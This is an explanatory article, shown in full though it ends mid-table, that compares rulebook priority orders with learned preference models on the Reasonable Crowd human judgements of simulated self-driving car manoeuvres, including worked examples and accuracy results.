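# Rulebooks and learned preference models compared on human judgements of driving

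## Priority rules, learned scores and human choices

A self-driving car approaching a parked vehicle on a narrow street can stay in its lane and pass close beside it, or cross slightly into the oncoming lane to leave more room. Either choice breaks a rule that most drivers accept, because the first brings the car too close to another vehicle and the second takes it onto the wrong side of the road. Engineers who build or test such a car need a way to decide which drive is more reasonable. Some write down the rules of driving and rank them by priority by hand. Others show people pairs of drives, ask which is more reasonable, and fit a model that predicts the answers.

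The hand-written priority orders are called rulebooks and come from the self-driving car industry. The fitted models come mostly from university robotics. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) at the car company Motional published a set of human choices between simulated drives and tested both a rulebook and several fitted models on it.

### Rules and violation scores

A scenario is a road layout plus the other road users and their movements. A realization is a scenario plus one way the car drives through it. Squeezing past the parked vehicle and crossing the centre line are two realizations of the same scenario.

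*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function r that gives every realization x a violation score r(x) of zero or more. A score of zero means that the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse breach.

How a breach is scored matters because a car will sometimes have to break a rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the score is 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score for a short breach as for a long one. The time spent above the limit is a more useful score, and multiplying it by the highest excess speed also accounts for how fast the car went. For collisions with people, they propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when a car cannot avoid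 hitting someone. Scores for different rules can have different units. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a car that reaches 1 metre into the left lane scores 1 metre against the rule of staying in lane.

Rules in a rulebook can cover more than traffic law. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) also counts comfort, efficiency and user preferences as rules, and Censi and colleagues allow a designer to learn a scoring function from data. Rulebooks and learned models therefore differ in how they turn a list of violation scores into a verdict, not in the rules themselves. Helou and colleagues use the same 14 hand-written rules for both.

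### How a rulebook ranks realizations

A rulebook, as Censi and colleagues define it, is a finite set of rules with a pre-order on it. The pre-order is a relation ≤ between rules, where r₁ ≤ r₂ means that r₂ ranks at least as high as r₁. Every rule stands in the relation to itself, and if r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₃, then r₁ ≤ r₃. Two different rules can then stand to each other in three ways, for which Wongpiromsarn gives examples:

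- Higher priority: r₁ ≤ r₂ holds but r₂ ≤ r₁ does not. Avoiding collisions ranks above the correct use of turn signals.
- Equal priority: both hold. Staying within the drivable area ranks level with respecting the lane direction.
- Incomparable: neither holds. The rulebook states no preference between the safety of property and the safety of animals.

Censi and colleagues deliberately allow rules to be incomparable, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little". A base rulebook can hold the priorities shared everywhere, and a country or manufacturer can then add its own. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never overturns a strict ranking given by the base rulebook.

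The ranking of rules determines the ranking of realizations. Realization x is at least as good as realization y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority on which x does better (r′(x) < r′(y)). If x is at least as good as y but not vice versa, x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable. Two realizations are equivalent only if they have the same score on every rule.

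In other words, each loss on one rule must be offset by a gain on a higher-priority rule, regardless of the size of either. Censi and colleagues show that the resulting relation between realizations is again a pre-order, so there can be no cycle in which a is better than b, b is better than c and c is better than a. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) states the definition in the same form.

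This invented example has three rules. Rule C covers collisions, and its score is the impact energy in kilojoules. Rule S requires the car to keep to the correct side of the road, and its score is how far the car crosses the centre line, in metres. Rule K requires 1 metre of clearance from parked vehicles, and its score is the shortfall in metres.

| Realization | What the car does | C | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
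| a | stays in its lane, passes at 0.4 m | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | crosses the line by 0.3 m, passes at 0.7 m | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | crosses the line by 0.6 m, passes at 1.0 m | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| d | stays in its lane and scrapes the parked vehicle | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose C ranks above both S and K, and S and K are incomparable. Realization c does worse than d on S, 0.6 against 0, but better on the higher-ranked C, so c is at least as good as d. However, d is not at least as good as c, because d does worse on C and no rule ranks above C. Hence c is strictly better than d, and so are a and b.

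Realizations a and c are incomparable. Realization a does worse on K and no better on any higher-priority rule, since the only rule above K is C, on which both score 0. Realization c does worse on S and, likewise, no better on any rule above S. Realization b is incomparable with both. The rulebook therefore rules out the scrape but does not rank the other three realizations. Placing S above K would give the order a, b, c, d, while placing K above S would give c, b, a, d.

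When S and K have equal priority, a better score on one cannot make up for a worse score on the other. Only a rule of strictly higher priority can do that, so a, b and c stay incomparable. To allow a trade-off, the designer must first merge the two rules into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights, which Censi and colleagues permit for rules of equal rank. With weight 1 on S and 3 on K, the merged scores are 1.8 for a, 1.2 for b and 0.6 for c, and c comes first. Wongpiromsarn's statement that weighted sums correspond to rules of equal importance is true once the designer has merged the rules in this way.

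### A shorter version and a stricter one

Helou and colleagues cite the 2019 definition but state it more briefly. They compare two realizations by the highest-priority rule that each violates. The realization whose rule ranks lower is better. If that rule is the same for both, the realization with the smaller violation score is better. If the two rules are incomparable, or if neither realization violates any rule, the realizations are incomparable.

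The short version and the formal definition agree for most pairs, but they differ in three cases. Two realizations that keep every rule are equivalent under the formal definition and incomparable under the short one, which makes no practical difference here because neither version ranks one above the other. The short version also doesn't rank two realizations that break the same top rule equally badly. For example, if S ranks above K, a fifth car might cross the line by 0.6 metres, as c does, but move over late and pass at 0.8 metres. The formal definition then applies the clearance rule and ranks c ahead. Finally, a realization may have no single highest breach. When S and K are incomparable, b breaks both, and the short version doesn't cover that case, but the formal definition does.

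Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) avoid incomparable rules in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. They group rules of equal priority into classes and rank the classes, which they call a total order over equivalence classes. Two drives are compared by the highest class in which each breaks a rule, and the drive whose class ranks lower wins. If the class is the same, the drive with the smaller maximum score in that class wins. If those scores are equal, the comparison moves to the next class down.

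In Xiao and colleagues' example, clearance from parked vehicles ranks above a class that holds both lane keeping and the speed limit. Of three drives, one breaks the clearance rule and loses to the other two. Those two have worst scores of 0.1 and 0.4 in the shared class, so the drive with 0.1 wins. Taking a maximum across different rules only makes sense if their scores are on a common scale, so they keep all scores between 0 and 1. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how much each rule counts, as weights do in other methods. They regard exact ties as too unlikely to matter because scores are continuous, though two drives that keep every rule tie at zero. The designer cannot leave a hard question about priority undecided.

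Neither form of rulebook can weigh a large breach of a lower rule against a tiny breach of a higher one. Helou and colleagues found a pair of drives in their data that closely resembles the parked-vehicle problem. In one realization the car passes much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Their rulebook places the correct side of the road above clearance, so it ranks the close pass as better. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest that a less strict structure could ignore a breach of a higher rule when it falls below some threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks for planning under uncertainty already use thresholds, counting only the amount by which the risk of violating a rule exceeds a tolerated level. Small risks to higher rules are therefore ignored, and lower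 rules can affect the choice.

### Learned scores and the Bradley–Terry formula

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that people find it hard to specify directly everything they want from a robot. A learned preference model instead uses people's choices to predict which of two realizations they will prefer. It is a reward model if it gives each realization x its own score s(x) and picks the one with the higher score.

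People do not all give the same answer, and the same person may waver, so the model needs a link between scores and the chance of an answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

P(x beats y) = exp(s(x)) / [exp(s(x)) + exp(s(y))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))]

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the chance, so a reward has no natural zero, whereas a violation score of zero means that the car kept the rule. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Helou and colleagues also use the formula to turn the votes on their pairs into labels.

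Most early work on driving assumed a linear reward. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) write the reward for a drive x as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of measured features, such as the car's speed or its distance from other cars, and w is a list of weights. The difference between the rewards for two drives x and y is then w·(φ(x) − φ(y)). They put this difference into the logistic formula above, which they call "softmax", to get the chance of each answer, so their model is Bradley–Terry with a linear score.

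It takes one more step to connect this with rules. Let the features be the violation scores, v(x), and let each weight be a penalty per unit of violation, so that s(x) = −w·v(x). Substituting gives

P(x beats y) = 1 / [1 + exp(w·(v(x) − v(y)))]

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes or a no from a list of inputs z, has the form

P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β₀ + β·z))]

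where β is a list of coefficients and β₀ is the intercept. Set z = v(x) − v(y), β = −w and β₀ = 0, and the two formulas are the same. The logistic regression of Helou and colleagues is exactly of this kind: its inputs are the differences between 14 violation scores, and it has no intercept. Leaving the intercept out is no mere convenience. If two realizations have identical scores, z is zero, and the model should give each an even chance, which happens only if β₀ is zero. Any other value would favour whichever realization happened to come first in the pair.

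With penalties of 5 per kilojoule on C, 1 per metre on S and 3 per metre on K, the four realizations in the table have rewards of −1.8, −1.2, −0.6 and −13. The model gives c a 77% chance of beating a and a 65% chance of beating b, and d almost certainly loses to each of the others. Every pair is comparable. If realization a passed at 0.9 metres instead of 0.4, it would be only 0.1 metre short of the required clearance, and its reward would rise to −0.3, above that of c. Under a rulebook with K above S, c would still win, however small the missing distance. A weighted sum and a priority order differ in this way, though with steep enough weights a sum can match a strict order on any finite set of pairs.

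The linear form is also rigid, because the tenth centimetre over the line adds the same penalty as the first and no rule changes the weight of another. It also depends on someone choosing the right features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to learn an additional feature from people's choices in a driving task. With this feature, the model predicted those choices better than with the hand-coded features alone.

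A learned preference model need not be a reward model. Helou and colleagues also train decision trees and random forests on the differences between two realizations' violation scores. These models compare the pair without having to score each realization separately, so they could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, a cycle that rulebooks and reward models cannot produce.

### Why choices and not demonstrations

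An older way to learn what people want from a car is to record them driving and infer a reward that would explain what they did, which roboticists call inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) gave an early alternative for driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They argued that people have trouble demonstrating some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, and trouble putting a number on how good a drive was, but find it easier to say which of two drives is better.

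Sadigh's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the work in full. The reward was linear in five features: keeping away from the road edges, staying in lane, speed, heading along the road, and distance from another car. For each question, the program constructed a pair of drives, rather than drawing one at random, so that either answer would eliminate as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible. In simulation, an artificial user answered according to known weights, and the program's estimate came close to them after 200 questions.

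Real people then answered 10 questions each, starting from a reference set of weights, and rated the resulting driving on a seven-point scale. They preferred it to driving from altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributed to the limits of the features and the simulator, so the study did not show that the method could capture differences between drivers.

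Later work added other reasons to distrust demonstrations. Bıyık and Sadigh note that what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate, so a person may not want a machine to drive the way they do. Bıyık (2021) describes a car that has learned from demonstrations and then meets an aggressive driver unlike any it has encountered. The car causes an accident by matching what its owner showed it. For trade-offs between rules, the strongest argument against demonstrations is probably practical. Nobody can ask drivers to demonstrate a choice between two collisions, but a simulator can produce both, and Helou and colleagues could build several ways through each scenario to bring out a particular conflict.

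Learning from human choices also has drawbacks. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call it very inefficient, because each choice gives a single either-or answer while the desired reward is a continuous function of many variables. They therefore combine choices with demonstrations. Demonstrations are also more realistic. Helou and colleagues concede that someone watching a simulated drive cannot easily judge its speed or comfort.

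### The same pairs and the same labels

A rulebook can also choose between two realizations, so researchers can test it directly against people's choices. They take a set of pairs, each with an aggregated label, the single "better" or "worse" verdict that they compute from many people's votes. They apply the rulebook and the learned model to the same pairs and measure the accuracy of each, which is the share of pairs where it picks the realization labelled better. Sadigh's experiments instead measured whether the method recovered known weights and whether people liked the resulting driving.

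"Reproducing human judgement" here means agreeing with the people who voted, which does not show that the car drove safely or lawfully. Helou and colleagues hold that there is no objectively best way to drive. Their rulebook and trained models start from the same violation scores, so a difference in accuracy comes from how each combines those scores. An error in the rules themselves affects both.

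The trained model has learned from the same kind of labels used in the test, so researchers must test it on scenarios it did not see in training. The rulebook of Helou and colleagues needs no training, and the experts who wrote it had no access to the data. But a rulebook can leave two realizations incomparable, while a label always favours one. Researchers must then leave the pair out, count it as a miss or get an answer from another source. Helou and colleagues pass such pairs to a small decision tree trained on the human choices, so the version of their rulebook that ranks every pair is partly a learned model.

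## The Reasonable Crowd judgements

Motional released the Reasonable Crowd data in July 2021. According to Helou and colleagues, researchers previously had no public collection of human choices on which to test models of driving behaviour. The data cover 92 scenarios and 576 realizations. Sixty-five people compared pairs of realizations, casting 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 votes per pair.

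### The simulated drives

Helou and colleagues at Motional built some of the scenarios by hand. To get more varied and complicated ones, they generated many candidate scenarios and drives with an in-house traffic simulator and selected from them by hand. They wanted situations in which driving rules conflict, because a car on the road will sometimes have only imperfect options. Few of the drives are therefore faultless, and about 14% of the pairs contain a collision. The team warns that the drives do not represent safe behaviour by a self-driving car and uses them only to evaluate rules and models.

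A scenario has about six realizations on average, but one on the urban map has 11, enough for 55 different pairs. Both realizations in a pair come from the same scenario. Each realization appears in about six pairs on average, so the researchers can later combine votes from several pairs to score it.

The scenarios all take place in sunny weather on two simple maps, an urban area with four-way intersections and a small suburb. An older version of Motional's 3D driving simulator turned each drive into a video.

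Sadigh and Bıyık used a program that chose each question based on previous answers, but Helou and colleagues did not. They describe their dataset as more realistic, much larger and more varied in its traffic situations than those of the earlier studies.

### The people and the question

The researchers recruited their annotators, the people who judged the pairs, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each annotator had to meet these conditions:

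- more than 3,000 approved tasks on the site, with an approval rating of at least 97%
- more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, which the researchers estimated from a questionnaire about travel habits
- a pass in a qualifying test made up of pairs that are easy to compare

The test could identify people who misunderstood the task or clicked at random, but not whose judgement was sound on a difficult pair. Because of the driving requirement, the votes reflect what North American drivers expect, and people used to other driving customs might choose differently.

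Each person cast an average of 624 votes. The votes were probably divided unevenly, because Helou and colleagues later required at least 10 distinct pairs from each annotator included in one of their comparisons.

For each question, an annotator watched two videos of the car going through the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. The team asked several people about each pair, partly to reduce noise and partly because people want different things from a driver.

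People do not always judge the more cautious drive to be more reasonable. In one pair of videos, the car in the first changes lanes to keep further from a pedestrian who is not on the road. In the second it passes closer to the pedestrian, and all 14 annotators preferred this drive. Helou and colleagues concluded that people found the lane change too conservative. The difference between caution and reasonableness matters to anyone reusing the data. ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, a guide to software that tests rulebooks on these votes, describes them as choices of the safer or more reasonable drive, but the annotators judged only reasonableness.

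### The rules and their scores

The researchers scored every realization on 14 rules, which they had written independently of the data. The rules include the following:

- **Collisions:** avoid hitting vulnerable road users, meaning people outside a vehicle such as pedestrians, and avoid hitting other vehicles.
- **Clearance from pedestrians:** keep a set distance from pedestrians on the road and, under a separate rule, from those off the road.
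- **Clearance from vehicles:** keep a set distance from vehicles on the left and, under a separate rule, from those on the right.
- **Position and speed:** drive on the correct side of the road, stay in lane and keep under the speed limit.

A program computes the violation scores from the car's recorded movements, not from the video. For the speed limit, Helou and colleagues describe a score that squares the excess speed before adding it up over the whole drive, so large excesses count for more. A car that exceeds the limit by 20 km/h for one second scores worse than one that exceeds it by 10 km/h for two seconds, because 20² × 1 is 400 and 10² × 2 is 200.

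*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for its own versions of many of these rules. The default score for clearance from vehicles is the largest shortfall at any moment, however long the car stays that close. The score for keeping to the correct side of the road adds up the area of the car on the wrong side at each time step, so a car that crosses the line slightly for a long time can score as badly as one that crosses it completely for a moment.

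One of the 2021 clearance rules requires the car to keep a greater distance from a pedestrian on the road when it is going faster. In one pair, the slower car had the larger violation score on this rule, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred it to the much faster car. Helou and colleagues took this as a sign that the required distance should increase more steeply with speed.

The car broke an average of about four rules per realization. It kept every rule in only about 4% of realizations, or roughly 23 of the 576. It most often broke the vehicle clearance rules and the rule about staying in lane. Collisions and breaches of the pedestrian clearance rules were much less common, so the data contain more evidence about how people judge a drift out of lane than about how they judge a near miss with a pedestrian.

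Most rules were broken independently of each other, which helps a fitted model separate their effects. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a car that hits a pedestrian has also come too close to one.

The votes also pointed to rules the researchers had left out. In one pair a pedestrian is using a crosswalk, but none of the 14 rules requires the car to give way there. Helou and colleagues concluded that a fuller set would need rules for crosswalks and comfort.

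### How far the annotators agreed

Helou and colleagues measure inter-annotator agreement on a pair by dividing the vote margin by the number of votes. If n₁ people prefer the first realization and n₂ prefer the second, the agreement is

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

A tie gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. A vote of 11 to 3 gives 8/14, or about 0.57. A clear majority can produce a value that looks low, because an agreement of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the annotators chose the same drive.

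The table shows how the 1,682 pairs are distributed. The second column converts agreement into the winning side's share of the vote, and the third lists the possible results when 14 people vote.

| Agreement | Winning side's share | Results with 14 votes | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 7–7, 8–6 | 180 | 10.7% |
| over 0.2, up to 0.4 | 60–70% | 9–5 | 146 | 8.7% |
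| over 0.4, up to 0.6 | 70–80% | 10–4, 11–3 | 325 | 19.3% |
| over 0.6, up to 0.8 | 80–90% | 12–2 | 268 | 15.9% |
| over 0.8, up to 1 | 90–100% | 13–1, 14–0 | 763 | 45.4% |

On almost half the pairs, more than 90% of annotators chose the same drive. On about a fifth, at most 70% chose the more popular drive. These close pairs limit how well any model can score.

The middle band holds more pairs than either of its neighbours, which may be mostly an effect of the vote counts rather than of the drives. When a pair has 14 votes, two of the possible results fall into the middle band and only one into each of the bands beside it. Several of the example pairs that Helou and colleagues show have 14 votes, though others have 20 or 34.

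The examples also give an idea of what people found easy or hard:

- A car passes too close to a vehicle on its left in one drive and to a vehicle on its right in the other. The vote was 11 to 3, an agreement of 0.57.
- A car hits a vehicle in one drive and a pedestrian in the other. The vote was 29 to 5 for the drive that hits the vehicle, an agreement of 0.71.
- A car meets pedestrians at a crosswalk in both drives. The vote was 13 to 7, an agreement of 0.30.

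Agreement may be low because people see the two drives clearly and want different things, or because they find the drives hard to tell apart and answer almost at random. The formula gives the same value in both cases.

### From votes to labels

Helou and colleagues derive the aggregated labels by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, described in the previous section, to all the votes, rather than taking the majority vote on each pair. The model gives each realization a score, and the label on a pair goes to the realization with the higher score. Nobody compared realizations from different scenarios, so scores can only be compared within a scenario.

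The result usually matches the majority vote, but it can differ when the vote is close. Suppose that a scenario has three realizations and that 14 people vote on each pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 8 to 6 for A |
| B against C | 13 to 1 for B |
| A against C | 9 to 5 for A |

A wins both of its direct votes, so majority voting would rank A first, B second and C third, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

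The first step is to count each realization's total wins. A has 8 + 9 = 17, B has 6 + 13 = 19 and C has 1 + 5 = 6. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that total wins are a "sufficient statistic" for the scores. This means that once the number of votes on each pair is fixed, two sets of votes with the same totals give the same scores, however the wins are spread over the pairs.

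The second step converts totals to ranks. The fitted scores make each realization's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Every pair here has 14 votes, so a realization's expected wins are 14 times the sum of its chances of beating the other two. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that ranking by this kind of sum gives the same order as ranking by score when the chance of winning always rises with the difference in scores. The Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition. B has the most wins, so it has the highest score, followed by A and then C.

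Solving the equations gives scores of about 1.41 for B, 1.20 for A and 0 for C, where setting C to 0 is an arbitrary choice. The fitted chances can then be compared with the votes:

| Pair | Fitted chance | Expected votes out of 14 | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 45% | 6.3 | 8 |
| B beats C | 80% | 11.3 | 13 |
| A beats C | 77% | 10.7 | 9 |

A's expected wins add up to 17, as they should, but are divided differently between its two opponents. The first pair is labelled as a preference for B, although most people who compared A and B directly preferred A.

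The reversal occurs because the model puts all three realizations on a single scale. Hamilton and colleagues show that the odds of A beating C must then equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The first two results therefore imply odds of 8/6 × 13/1, or about 17 to 1, for A against C, but the direct vote gives only 9 to 5. No set of scores can match all three results, and the scores that fit best put B slightly ahead of A because B beat C by much more than A did.

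Whether this label is better than the majority verdict depends on why the votes disagree. An 8–6 vote is weak evidence, since 14 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 79% of the time, so it is sensible to use the other 28 votes as well. But people may use different criteria to compare A with B than to compare either with C. For example, C might involve a collision, while A and B differ only in how much room they leave. In that case, the size of B's win over C is little evidence of whether B is better than A, and using the label means overruling people who compared A and B directly.

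In the actual data, the number of votes varies from pair to pair, and a realization that appears in more pairs can collect more wins without being better. Total wins alone therefore do not determine the order, so the researchers have to fit the full model.

The method takes the labels in each scenario from a single ranking, so they cannot form a cycle, even if the majority votes do. A pair with a 7–7 vote still gets a label if the two scores differ at all. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* describes a variant that can leave a pair undecided when there are too few votes to rank it, but the labels of Helou and colleagues have no undecided category.

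The agreement value, by contrast, comes only from the direct votes on a pair. In the example, the pair A and B has an agreement of 0.14 in favour of A but a label in favour of B. The ScenicRules guide's stated aim is to match the order most humans prefer, which is close but not identical to what the 2021 labels record.

### What the videos could not show

Helou and colleagues acknowledge that the videos do not always make clear whether a collision occurred, and that this lowered the quality of the votes. They argue that noise had a limited effect on their analysis because they combined many votes into each label. Combining votes reduces the effect of mistakes that differ from person to person, but it does not help if the video hides an impact and all the annotators make the same mistake. The violation score would still include the collision, and a rulebook that ranked the drive last would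 lose a point for disagreeing with people who could not see the collision. Unclear images may also explain some of the five votes for the drive in which the car hits a pedestrian.

The other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car. If the car pulls out in front of another vehicle, that vehicle keeps going, though a real driver would probably brake. Some collisions and near misses in the data may therefore be caused as much by the simulation as by the car's driving, and annotators have to decide how much to blame the car.

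Speed and comfort are hard to judge on screen, but the preference for the slower car near a pedestrian suggests that people could notice a large difference in speed. A smaller difference or brief hard braking would be easier to miss. When Chang and colleagues reused the data in 2026, they left out their rules on progress and passenger comfort because of limitations in the dataset.

The two maps contain no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and no cars drive in reverse. The votes therefore provide no direct evidence about how people would weigh running a red light against a collision, or how much room they think a car should give a cyclist.

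## The 2021 test of a rulebook against trained models

Helou and colleagues used the votes to test a rulebook and seven kinds of trained model. This test appears to be the first direct comparison of the two approaches on human judgements of driving. The rulebook and the models all received the same 14 violation scores for each realization and used them to pick the more reasonable realization in a pair.

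In Helou and colleagues' detailed results, the best trained model, a random forest, agreed with the aggregated label on 82.3% of pairs. The rulebook, with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it left undecided, reached 78.4%. They still considered the rulebook arguably better on safety, because it always ranks a drive with a collision below one without.

### The expert rulebook

Subject-matter experts wrote the rulebook without access to the dataset. They ranked the rule against hitting vulnerable road users first, followed by avoiding any other collision. Further down, keeping to the correct side of the road ranks above keeping enough distance from vehicles on the right.

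The experts left four pairs of rules incomparable. They did not rank clearance from pedestrians on the road against clearance from pedestrians off it, or clearance from vehicles on the left against clearance from vehicles on the right. The other two pairs involve three further rules.

The rulebook's verdict on two drives depends only on the highest-priority rule that each breaks, so an engineer can explain any verdict by naming one or two rules. For this reason, Helou and colleagues consider the rulebook by far the easiest of their models to interpret.

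### The trained models

For each pair of realizations, a trained model receives 14 numbers, which are the violation scores of the first minus those of the second. It outputs +1 if the first is more reasonable and −1 otherwise. Helou and colleagues chose this input for simplicity, but it omits the size of the individual violations. Falling short of the required clearance by 0.1 metres in one drive and 0.3 metres in the other gives the same difference as falling short by 0.9 and 1.1 metres.

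Logistic regression multiplies each difference by a fitted weight and adds up the results. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each to a single difference, such as whether the first drive's score on the speed rule exceeds the second's by more than some amount. Each outcome leads to another test or to a prediction. The fitting procedure chooses the tests and cut-offs that best separate the pairs people labelled one way from those they labelled the other.

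A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the training pairs. It can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses, for example that people mind a drift out of lane more when the car is also speeding. But it is hard to tell why it ranked one drive above another. Helou and colleagues class it and a neural network as non-interpretable, and logistic regression, single decision trees, Bayesian networks and linear support vector machines as interpretable.

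The forest compares pairs without scoring each realization, so it is not strictly a reward model and can produce cycles. Even a single small tree can do so. Suppose a tree picks the drive with the smaller clearance shortfall if the two shortfalls differ by more than 0.5 metres, and otherwise picks the drive that crosses the centre line less. These three invented drives then have no consistent order:

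| Realization | Distance over the line (m) | Clearance shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The shortfalls of A and B differ by only 0.4 metres, so the tree uses the centre line and ranks B above A. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But the shortfalls of A and C differ by 0.8 metres, so it ranks A above C. These rankings form a cycle, so a car could not use the tree to choose among the three drives.

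A tree may also give contradictory answers on a single pair. Swapping the two drives reverses the sign of every difference, but a tree's structure doesn't ensure that its answer reverses too. Logistic regression without an intercept has neither problem, because it is a reward model.

The labels in each scenario of this test come from a single ranking, so a model that puts three drives in a cycle must get at least one of the three pairs wrong. The forest still had the highest accuracy in the detailed results, so cycles cannot have been a large handicap. They matter more when a model is used to choose among many possible drives than when it is scored on pairs.

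### The pairs without a verdict

The rulebook left 118 of the 1,682 pairs incomparable, about 7%. In most of these pairs, the highest-priority rules the drives break are left clearance and right clearance. In the others, neither drive breaks any rule.

The rulebook agreed with the label on 78.9% of the remaining 1,564 pairs, or about 1,234. Over the whole dataset, agreement would be 73.4% if the other 118 pairs all counted as misses, or about 76.9% on average if a coin toss decided each one.

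Helou and colleagues instead trained a decision tree on the human labels and used it for pairs that the rulebook did not rank. They limited the tree to four levels, so that each pair goes through at most four tests and the tree stays easy to follow. The combination scored 78.4%.

The tree seems to do somewhat better than a coin flip, but the published averages don't show by how much. Weighting the combination's accuracy at each level of inter-annotator agreement by the number of pairs gives about 77.3% overall, not 78.4%. A difference of 1.1 points can arise from averaging over test sets of unequal size, and it equals most of the tree's apparent gain.

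When neither drive breaks a rule, all 14 differences are zero, so a model that works from these inputs can only guess which drive people preferred. People still chose one, so they must have based their choice on something outside the 14 rules, perhaps comfort.

For the left and right clearance pairs, however, the scores do contain useful information. In the example that Helou and colleagues show, 11 of 14 people chose the drive with the larger breach on the right and the smaller one on the left. The experts had no reason to care more about one side than the other, but declaring the two rules incomparable also ruled out any comparison between a slight breach on one side and a severe breach on the other.

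They could have written a single rule for both sides and scored it by the larger of the two shortfalls. This rule would have ranked most of the 118 pairs without any training data, but not necessarily as people did.

Adding the tree also weakens one advantage of a rulebook. Censi and colleagues proved that a rulebook's rankings contain no cycles, but the proof doesn't cover verdicts from a separate tree. If two drives pass too close on the right and a third passes too close on the left, the rulebook ranks the first two by the size of the breach, and the tree compares each of them with the third. The three verdicts may then form a cycle.

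### Testing on unseen scenarios

To test the trained models on scenarios they had not seen, Helou and colleagues divided the data into five parts, or folds. They trained each model on four folds, tested it on the fifth and repeated this until every fold had served as the test set.

The researchers kept all the pairs from a scenario in the same fold. Each realization appears in about six pairs on average, so a random division of the pairs would have let information leak from training to testing. A model trained on five comparisons involving one realization could predict the sixth fairly well without having learned anything general about driving. With 92 scenarios and five folds, each test covers about 18 scenarios that were not used in training.

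Most of the models also have settings to choose before fitting, such as how many levels a tree may have. Choosing the setting that scores best on the test fold would make the model look better than it is. Helou and colleagues therefore split the four training folds again, into 10 parts, and used only these to compare settings, a method called nested cross-validation. They repeated the whole procedure 10 times, which gives 50 test results for each model.

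The procedure shows how well a model handles new scenarios of the same kind, drawn from the same two maps and simulator and judged by the same group of annotators. A trained model can benefit from regularities that hold only in this dataset, such as the other road users never reacting to the car, but the rulebook can't because it was written without reference to the data. A comparison on a different dataset might therefore favour the rulebook more.

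### Accuracy

Helou and colleagues give these results in detail:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of annotators who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3 ± 2.4% | 61.4 ± 11.2% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 ± 2.5% | 70.5 ± 7.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4 ± 2.8% | 75.8 ± 8.3% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4 ± 3.5% | 76.5 ± 8.5% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Either realization can come first in a pair, so always favouring the first gives a model no advantage.

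The ± figures seem to reflect mainly which scenarios were in the test fold. The rulebook's output is the same in every run for 93% of the pairs, so its result could hardly vary by 2.8 points for any other reason.

Logistic regression and the rulebook with its tree are less than a point apart. The rulebook's 78.9% without the tree is not directly comparable with logistic regression's score, because it covers only the 1,564 pairs that the rulebook could rank. The decision tree alone scored two points less than the combination. On this evidence, a priority order that experts wrote without data was at least as good as the most readable of the fitted models. Only the forest is clearly ahead of the others in the table.

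The last column compares the models with individual people. For each annotator who judged at least 10 different pairs, Helou and colleagues checked how often the annotator and the model each agreed with the labels on those pairs. The median annotator agreed 84.1% of the time. About 61% of annotators agreed with the labels more often than the forest did, and about 76% agreed more often than the rulebook with its tree. The comparison slightly favours the annotators because their votes helped to determine the labels.

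Accuracy depends heavily on how far people agreed about a pair:

| Agreement | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Rulebook with tree | Decision tree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
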